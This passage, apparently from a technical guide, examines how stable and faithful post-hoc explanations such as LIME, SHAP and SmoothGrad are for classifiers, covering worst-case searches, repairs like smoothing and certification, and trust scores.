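A high average can also hide a severe failure. If 99 of 100 neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 with the original explanation and one has −0.5, the average is still 0.89. But a low average does show that the explanation is not robust, once noise has been ruled out, because the worst case cannot be better than the average.

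Huang and colleagues measured both the average case and the worst case on the same networks. For the average case, they estimated the probability that a random neighbour of an input keeps its class but has an explanation that correlates below 0.4 with the original explanation. Such neighbours can be too rare to find by plain sampling, so the researchers split the estimate into stages. The first stage finds the tenth of the neighbours whose explanations diverge most from the original. Each later stage generates new neighbours as extreme as these and again finds the top tenth. Multiplying the shares gives the probability, so five stages reach one in 100,000. For one set of digits, this took 15,000 samples, while plain sampling would have needed about 11 million for the same precision.

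| Dataset | Correlation in the worst case found | Typical share of random neighbours below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 2 in 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 8 in a billion |
| CelebA | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion |

The worst cases are about equally bad on all three datasets, but the chance of hitting a bad case at random differs by a factor of tens of millions. The right-hand column is a reasonable guide to the risk from measurement error if the errors resemble the random changes in the test. Assessing the risk of manipulation requires the middle column, because an adversary does not choose changes at random.

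Methods can also rank differently in the two kinds of test. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, KernelSHAP was the least robust of three methods overall, but its extreme values were lower than those of Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output. Extreme values found by sampling are still lower than the true worst case. Huang and colleagues calculated maximum sensitivity, a common measure of the largest change in an explanation, from random images and from images found by their genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm's images gave values 2.4 times as high on MNIST, 8.5 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as high on CelebA.

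### What to report

Readers can judge a worst-case result only if the report gives the conditions of the search. The entries on the right describe an invented search against LIME on loan applications.

| Item | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Budget | loan amount ±$50, income ±1%, all other features fixed; largest change used: $40 |
| Constraint actually achieved | same class; default probability moved from 0.712 to 0.716, with a tolerance of 0.01 |
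| Divergence | the search lowered the rank correlation; two of the top four features also changed |
| Baseline | repeated runs correlate at 0.94 and 0.92; runs across the two inputs at 0.71 |
| Random changes of the same size | average correlation across inputs 0.91 |
| Seeds | one set for the search, 20 new ones per input for the final figures |
| Effort | 300 candidates from each of five starting points, 5,000 probe points per explanation |
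| Failed searches | 100 applications tested; change confirmed for 37, none found for 63 |

The achieved values in the first two rows matter more than the limits, since a change only a tenth the size of the limit is more alarming than one that had to reach it. The report should give the measure that the search optimised and at least one that it did not, because a search can find changes that score well only through quirks of the measure it optimises. It should also name the model version, the explainer's settings and any reference data.

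The 63 applications in the last row are not proven robust, because the search may have stopped too early, followed a poor stand-in, or started on a plateau. Testing 500,000 random neighbours and finding no failures would not prove robustness either. It would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6 in a million fail, and a typical CelebA image would pass that test easily despite having a disastrous neighbour. An evaluator can check that the search is able to find failures by running it on a model with a known one, such as the function with the ripple. If the search misses it, finding no failure in the real model is very weak evidence of robustness. If the search finds it, the 63 results are somewhat more reassuring, but only a proof that covers every input within the budget could rule out a worse neighbour.

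## Deciding what failed and choosing a repair

In the invented loan audit, the search confirmed a changed explanation for 37 of 100 applications. The evaluator has to decide what to fix. The model may behave differently at the two inputs, or the explainer may give different explanations even though the model behaves the same way at both. The question "which features counted?" may also have several acceptable answers. Each case needs a different repair, and researchers disagree about which is most common.

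### The model, the explainer or the question

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the model, because their gradient maps correctly showed its changing sensitivity. Linear models support this view, since no attack can change their gradients. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model's explanations need no separate repair. If the model is at fault, a steadier map would hide the fact that tiny changes to an image shift the network's sensitivity elsewhere, which a doctor using the map to decide where to take a biopsy should know.

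Linear models also provide the best evidence that the explainer can be at fault. LIME can miss one of a linear model's features, as Garreau and von Luxburg found, or reverse the sign of a coefficient at a bin edge. A linear model has no curvature, so LIME's bins and weights must be responsible. A robust model therefore doesn't guarantee robust explanations from every explainer.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that there is no unique true reason for a complicated model's decision. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan, where the lender benefits if the applicant can't contest the decision. Because there is no unique reason, the lender can influence the explanation by choosing the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of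 the model and the reference data. These are ordinary choices that don't require tampering, so an examiner would find it hard to object to any of them.

Their experiments show how much explanations can vary with these choices. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed for a case on which they agreed. On German Credit, every applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, each describing a change that would have reversed the decision. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another.

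One could object that explanations should differ, because two models may reach their predictions differently and LIME and SHAP measure different things. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and say this is their point. Tests can rule out unreasonable methods, such as one that ignores the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable methods is more correct. This is a strong argument about who gets to choose the explanation, but it doesn't show that an explanation is wrong once someone has fixed the model, the method and the comparison.

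### Observations that separate the causes

The most direct test of an explainer is to run it on a model whose correct explanation is known. The evaluator can build a linear model with the same features as the real one and explain the same inputs with the same settings. If the explanations still change between nearby inputs by more than the correct explanation does, the explainer is causing the instability. For a gradient method or LIME without bins, the correct explanation is the list of the linear model's slopes. For SHAP, it is each slope times the difference between the feature's value and its reference mean.

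Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call such results reassuring sanity checks that do not cover the complex models people want explained. They also write that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear function. This is not generally true when LIME bins the features, so the evaluator should run the check with the same bins used for the explanation. A known function with some curvature is a useful second test.

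The real model can be tested by making the same change at both inputs. Let r and r′ be the model's actual responses to the change, and e and e′ the responses that the two explanations predict. By the triangle inequality,

|e − r| + |e′ − r′| ≥ |e − e′| − |r − r′|.

Suppose the explanations predict that a larger loan will raise the default probability by 0.30 for the original application and by 0.05 for its near-copy, but the actual increases are 0.20 and 0.22. The predicted increases differ by 0.25 and the actual ones by 0.02, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.23. At least one explanation is therefore wrong by 0.115 or more. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) similarly proves that when an explanation is much more sensitive than its model to small changes in the input, the worst error in the neighbourhood cannot fall below a certain level.

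The decision about what failed can depend on the size of the change. The function with a hidden ripple, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂), has gradient (1, 1) at (0, 0) and gradient (1, −1) at (0, 0.0314).

| Increase in x₂ | Response at (0, 0) | Response at (0, 0.0314) | Gradients predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.001 and −0.001 |
| 1 | −0.005 | +0.005 | +1 and −1 |

For a change of 0.001, the gradients are right, and their instability comes from the model. For a change of 1, the model's output changes by almost the same amount at both inputs, and both gradients are wrong by about 1. An evaluator should decide which changes matter to the reader before deciding whether the model or the explanation failed. For example, knowing the effect of saving one more cent doesn't help an applicant who could save another $1,000.

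| Observation | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| A linear model's explanation also changes | explainer | remove the bins, or change the sampling |
| The model's responses to relevant changes differ as much as the explanations | model | retrain it to be smoother, or report the sensitivity |
| The responses agree, but the gradients differ | explainer uses too small a scale | average over a wider neighbourhood |
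| Two explanations are stable and accurate for their own comparisons, but disagree | question | fix the comparison before explaining |

### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad can steady the ripple's gradient, which is cos(100x₂) in x₂. If ε is the normal noise added to each copy of the input, with standard deviation σ, the average gradient over the copies is

E[cos(100(x₂ + ε))] = cos(100x₂) · e^(−100²σ²/2).

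With a width of σ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 and the slope swings between ±0.135 instead of ±1. With σ = 0.03, the exponent is −4.5 and the slope stays within ±0.011, so the two gradients that pointed in different directions become (1, 0.011) and (1, −0.011). The ripple repeats every 0.063, and a width of about half that distance is enough to average most of it away.

These figures assume an unlimited number of copies. With too few, averaging replaces sensitivity to the input with sampling noise. At σ = 0.03, the slope of a single copy has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so an average of 50 copies has a standard error of 0.1, nine times the remaining swing. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 5,000 copies.

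Someone without access to gradients can get the same average by fitting a straight line. Draw points a = x + ε around the input, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each feature, and fit a linear surrogate without weights or a penalty. With unlimited points, the fit minimises

E[(f(x + ε) − β₀ − β · ε)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to βᵢ to zero gives E[εᵢ f(x + ε)] = σ²βᵢ, because the noise has a mean of zero and its components are independent. The normal density p also satisfies εᵢp = −σ² ∂p/∂εᵢ. Integrating by parts therefore moves the derivative from p to f:

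βᵢ = E[εᵢ f(x + ε)] / σ² = E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε)].

The left-hand side is the surrogate's slope, and the right-hand side is SmoothGrad's average gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved this equality in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) and named this version of LIME, for continuous features, C-LIME. C-LIME doesn't use bins. Gaudel and colleagues' Smoothed LIME uses nearly the same method for tabular data.

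Agarwal and colleagues also bound how fast the averaged explanation can change. If the length of the gradient never exceeds G, then according to their theorem, moving the input by a distance t changes the explanation by at most Gt/(2σ). The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake when slopes can be positive or negative. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, but near zero the averaged slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.5/σ. Correcting the constant in the same argument gives Gt/σ. Wider averaging still makes the explanation steadier, and the bound still does not grow with the number of features.

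In the theorem, the number of samples that is sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and has an additional factor of the number of features for C-LIME. At a failure probability of 5%, going from 20 features to 2,000 raises the SmoothGrad bound by a factor of about 1.8 and the C-LIME bound by a factor of about 180. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory suggests, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME. Smaller widths also needed fewer samples, so a width that looks more stable in a test with few samples may just have less sampling noise.

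### Making the network smoother

If the model's own responses are erratic at the relevant scale, the repair has to change the model. One option is to replace relu with softplus. When the input to a neuron moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of relu jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of softplus goes from 0.27 to 0.73 at β = 10, and only from 0.475 to 0.525 at β = 1. For a single neuron, softplus's slope equals the average of relu's slope when logistic noise with a standard deviation of 1.8/β is added to the input. Softplus therefore acts much like SmoothGrad, but needs only one pass and no random sampling.

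Replacing relu with softplus changes the network's outputs. Softplus exceeds relu by up to 0.07 per neuron at β = 10 and by up to 0.69 at β = 1, and these differences can add up across layers. An evaluator who explains a softplus copy of a relu network has to check that the two agree, or the explanation will describe a model that nobody uses. Retraining the network with softplus and using that version avoids the mismatch. When Ghorbani and colleagues retrained a small image classifier this way for a separate measurement, its accuracy stayed at 73%.

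A second option is to add a penalty on the size of the Hessian to the training objective. As the earlier results on tabular data showed, this does not reliably protect the ranking of features with similar scores. Chen and colleagues therefore also reward the model for wide gaps between the top k features and the rest. Their method, R2ET, minimises

classification loss − λ₁ · (sum of the gaps) + λ₂ · ‖H‖,

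averaged over the training data. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and λ₁ = 0 gives back the plain curvature penalty.

R2ET does not guarantee a stable ranking, because it relies on the average gap between two features' scores along the path from the original input to a neighbour. If the gap falls steadily from 0.04 to −0.01, the average is still positive, at 0.015, even though the two features have swapped places by the end. R2ET may also push apart the scores of two features that are about equally useful for the prediction. This makes the ranking more stable, but the difference in scores is artificial.

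Training on attacked examples takes more computation, because the search for an attack has to run again for each training example. Chen, Guo and colleagues warn in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, a later version of the work on R2ET, that this training may also lead to an arms race between attacks and defences.

Singh and colleagues use attacked examples in a method called ART, which trains the gradient map to resemble the image. Write g(x) for the gradient map. By the triangle inequality, the largest change in g within a budget ε is at most

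2 · max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε.

If the map stays close to the image, it can't change much when the image hardly changes. At each training step, ART searches for a small change to the image that makes the map less like it, and then trains the network on the changed image. Singh and colleagues used Ghorbani and colleagues' method to attack the trained networks' integrated gradients, and measured the share of top pixels that remained among the top pixels. They also compared ordinary adversarial training, which uses images altered to change the predicted class.

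| Dataset | Top pixels kept, standard training | Adversarial training | ART | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 40% | 69% | 93% | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 60% | 40% | 61% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 69% | 86% | 92% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Flower | 38% | 81% | 80% | 93.9% | 93.2% |

ART greatly improved the explanations on three datasets but lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about one point or less on the other two. On SVHN, it hardly changed the share of top pixels kept, although the rank correlation over all pixels rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Adversarial training on SVHN raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 50% but reduced the overlap of the top pixels. A model that resists attacks on its predictions can therefore still have explanations that are unstable by some measures,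 which limits how widely "robust explanations for free" applies.

It is also unclear whether ART's objective produces faithful explanations. The gradient would equal the image only if the score were ½‖x‖² plus a constant, which is the same function for every class and so can't tell classes apart. ART counters this by requiring the correct class's map to resemble the image more than the runner-up's does. Its maps also located birds in photographs well, but a map can mark the bird correctly without showing which parts of it the network used. For loan data, there is no reason to expect a feature's influence to resemble its value.

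### Combining several explainers

An attack designed for one explainer may leave other explainers' outputs largely unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack that made a guided-backpropagation map resemble a chosen target, while the average of three other methods' maps was more resistant. Averaging also reduces the attack's effect when the attacked method is included, because if only one of four maps changes, the average changes by a quarter as much.

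The protection is much weaker when the explainers share a weakness. With m explainers whose errors have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of r, averaging multiplies the variance by

(1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

Averaging four explainers whose errors are independent and equally variable reduces the variance to 0.25 times that of a single explainer. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6, the factor is 0.7, which lowers the standard deviation by only 16%. Four gradient methods on a sharply curved network may well have highly correlated errors, and an attacker who knows about the averaging can attack the average itself.

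It is also unclear what an average of different explainers' outputs means. Take f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and suppose x₁ equals its mean in the reference data while x₂ does not. SHAP gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ does not distinguish this case from the average. The gradient splits the credit equally. Averaging the two gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂, which measures neither what distinguishes this case from the average nor how sensitive the output is to each feature. Combining explainers makes the most sense when they estimate the same quantity, such as the averaged gradient. In an adversarial setting, it also lets the provider choose which explainers to include.

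### What a certificate guarantees

Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, developed CORGI, which proves that no change within a given radius can alter which pixels score highest in a class activation map (CAM). A CAM is a coarse map made by adding up the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance for the predicted class. CORGI works in three steps:

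1. For a radius δ, it passes bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives each pixel of the map a lower limit L and an upper limit U that hold for every image whose pixels differ from the original's by at most δ.
2. It compares the smallest L among the top k pixels with the largest U among the rest. If the smallest L is at least as large, no pixel can enter or leave the top group.
3. It repeats the test with other radii to find the largest one that it can certify.

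If the smallest L is 0.62 and the largest U is 0.58, the top group is safe. At a larger radius, the limits might be 0.55 and 0.66, so the test would fail. That failure does not prove that an image within that radius changes the top group, because the limits may be loose.

For one "no entry" sign, CORGI certified the top 15 pixels at a radius of 0.0009. An attack at 0.002 left 14 of them in the top group, and an attack at 0.07 left 3. On average, the certified radii were four to five times smaller than the changes attacks needed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the search range suggests, 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the certificate for the sign does not cover any other image stored in that format.

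The certificate guarantees which pixels stay in the top set, but not their order or the predicted class. A separate certificate can cover the class, and both guarantees then hold within the smaller of the two radii. Gu and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee, that the top k pixels stay within a larger group, which is useful when several scores are nearly tied. Their network had only four small convolutional layers, and bounds of this kind usually become looser as networks get deeper.

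### The cost of stability

Measuring stability is of little use without also measuring the fidelity of the same explanations, because a method that returned the same scores for every input would have an infinite certified radius.

Averaging the ripple is a real repair, but it has drawbacks as well as benefits. The table compares the effect of raising x₂ from zero as predicted by the plain gradient and by the average at σ = 0.03.

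| Increase in x₂ | Actual change in output | Plain gradient predicts | Averaged gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | −0.0054 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | −0.0051 | 1 | 0.011 |

For the smallest change, the plain gradient is off by 0.0016 and the averaged gradient by 0.0083, so averaging makes the error about five times larger. For a change of 1, averaging reduces the error from about 1 to 0.016. Averaging improves fidelity for changes larger than the averaging width and reduces it for smaller ones.

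Tan and Tian argue that this kind of trade-off exists for any model. They prove that combining a fragile model with a smoothing kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, and that for SmoothGrad this can make them less faithful. Their experiments cover six explanation methods and four network architectures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues instead that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations, because without it several conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist. It acknowledges that results depend on how faithfulness is measured.

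The inequality for e and r reconciles much of this. If an explanation changes far more between two inputs than the model's responses do, it must be wrong at one or both inputs, and making it steadier removes the error that this excess change makes unavoidable. Once the explanation changes as little as the responses, further smoothing can only hide real differences. The best explanation is therefore exactly as stable as the model at the chosen scale.

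The choice of measure also matters in practice. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, a method for stabilising image explanations. For two of the explainers, MeTFA slightly worsened the usual fidelity scores, which measure how quickly the prediction rises or falls as the most important pixels are added or deleted. A combined score stayed about the same. MeTFA did significantly better on versions of the scores that also account for changes to the input. Those versions directly reward stability, so an evaluator should report the ordinary scores alongside them.

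Inspecting explanations cannot replace measuring their fidelity. On a breast-cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

### When an explanation is informative

A stable and correct explanation can still be trivial, so Günther and colleagues ask what a reader learns from it. They take all the functions the model might be, given what the reader knows about it, and keep those that make the same prediction for the input. The explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that would also have the same explanation leaves a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity).

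By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, because a differentiable function can have a given value and slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. It becomes informative when the reader also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative when the reader knows that the tree is shallow.

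A limit M on the curvature shows how this works. If the slope in some direction is g, a move of length t in that direction changes the output by

gt ± ½Mt².

With g = 1 and t = 0.1, the change is 0.1 ± 0.005 if M is 1. If M is 100, as for the ripple, the change is 0.1 ± 0.5, so the reader cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall. The provider could disclose M or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Stability then adds information, because it extends a statement about one point to a whole region. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such a guarantee, an auditor learns nothing tangible from current local explanations of complex models.

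That conclusion concerns what a reader can deduce with certainty. A developer who has tested the model extensively knows more than the fact that it is differentiable, and may still learn something from a gradient. Someone who receives a refusal letter usually doesn't have that knowledge.

### Scoring stability and fidelity together

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine the two measures in a Trust Score, T = αR + βF, with equal weights by default. R is 1 minus the average divergence between the explanations of an input and of ten noisy copies. For F, they replace the top k features with their means and calculate

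F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|,

averaged over several values of k. They tested SHAP and LIME on three models that classify malnutrition levels in Madagascar, and on regularised versions of the same models.

Their results show how a degenerate explanation can get a high stability score. For some cases, SHAP gave every feature of an XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) a score of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a tiny constant to each score, which gave all 83 features equal shares in those cases. With this correction, SHAP's robustness on XGBoost was 0.978, the highest of all.

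A more serious problem is that the fidelity formula gives 1 when removing the top features leaves the prediction unchanged, while Ralinirina and colleagues read a value near 1 as a sign that the prediction shifts noticeably. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave 0.984, which they took as evidence that these features are important. Under the formula, that value means the prediction changed by only 1.6% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. The published Trust Scores for this network are 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. Replacing the fidelity value F with 1 − F changes them to 0.43 and 0.47, which reverses their order.

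The evidence is also limited to one dataset of 253 records, with only three in the smallest class, and an audit of 30 cases. R mixes the effect of changing the input with the explainer's sampling noise. The right weights for R and F depend on the application. Even with a corrected F, a constant explanation with R = 1 and F = 0 would score 0.5, the same as an explanation with R = F = 0.5.

It is safer to report stability and fidelity separately and require a minimum for each. Scoring a constant explanation and a randomly ordered list shows how well an uninformative method can do. The evaluator can then measure stability and fidelity at each strength of the repair, such as each value of σ, and choose the weakest one that makes the explanation stable enough.

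### Fixing the question or simplifying the model

None of these repairs resolves a disagreement between two explanations that are each accurate for the comparison they make. Someone has to choose the comparison, and in an adversarial setting the provider should not choose it alone. A regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the reference group before anyone sees the results. That would remove much of the provider's discretion, though the provider could still choose among equally accurate models.

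Bordt and colleagues doubt that examiners need the explanations at all. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to query the model, and can then test it directly for discrimination with data of their own choice. Direct testing suits an examiner who wants to know whether a lender treats groups differently. It helps Alice less, because American law entitles her to the principal reasons for her refusal, and a test of the whole model does not reveal them.

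The more radical solution is to use a model that people can read, such as a short scorecard or a shallow decision tree. A scorecard is its own explanation, so there are no probe points or bandwidth to choose and no surrogate that might fit badly. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong". They also conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple, and they prove versions of this for several common methods. If they are right, anyone who keeps a complex model must accept that its explanations will be unreliable for some inputs.

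Supporters of complex models reply that simple ones can be less accurate, and that excluding neural networks would hold back applications in areas such as medicine. The loss of accuracy depends on the task, and a lender can measure it by training both kinds of model on the same data. For photographs, a readable model that works on raw pixels is rarely realistic.

Readable models do not remove all ambiguity either. If two measures of income, x₁ and x₂, are almost identical for every applicant, the scores 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ lead to nearly the same decisions, but the first uses one measure and the second uses both, so the reasons given for a decision differ. The lender can pick the version it prefers. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. An applicant can at least see which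 version the lender chose and check by hand that it produces the decision.
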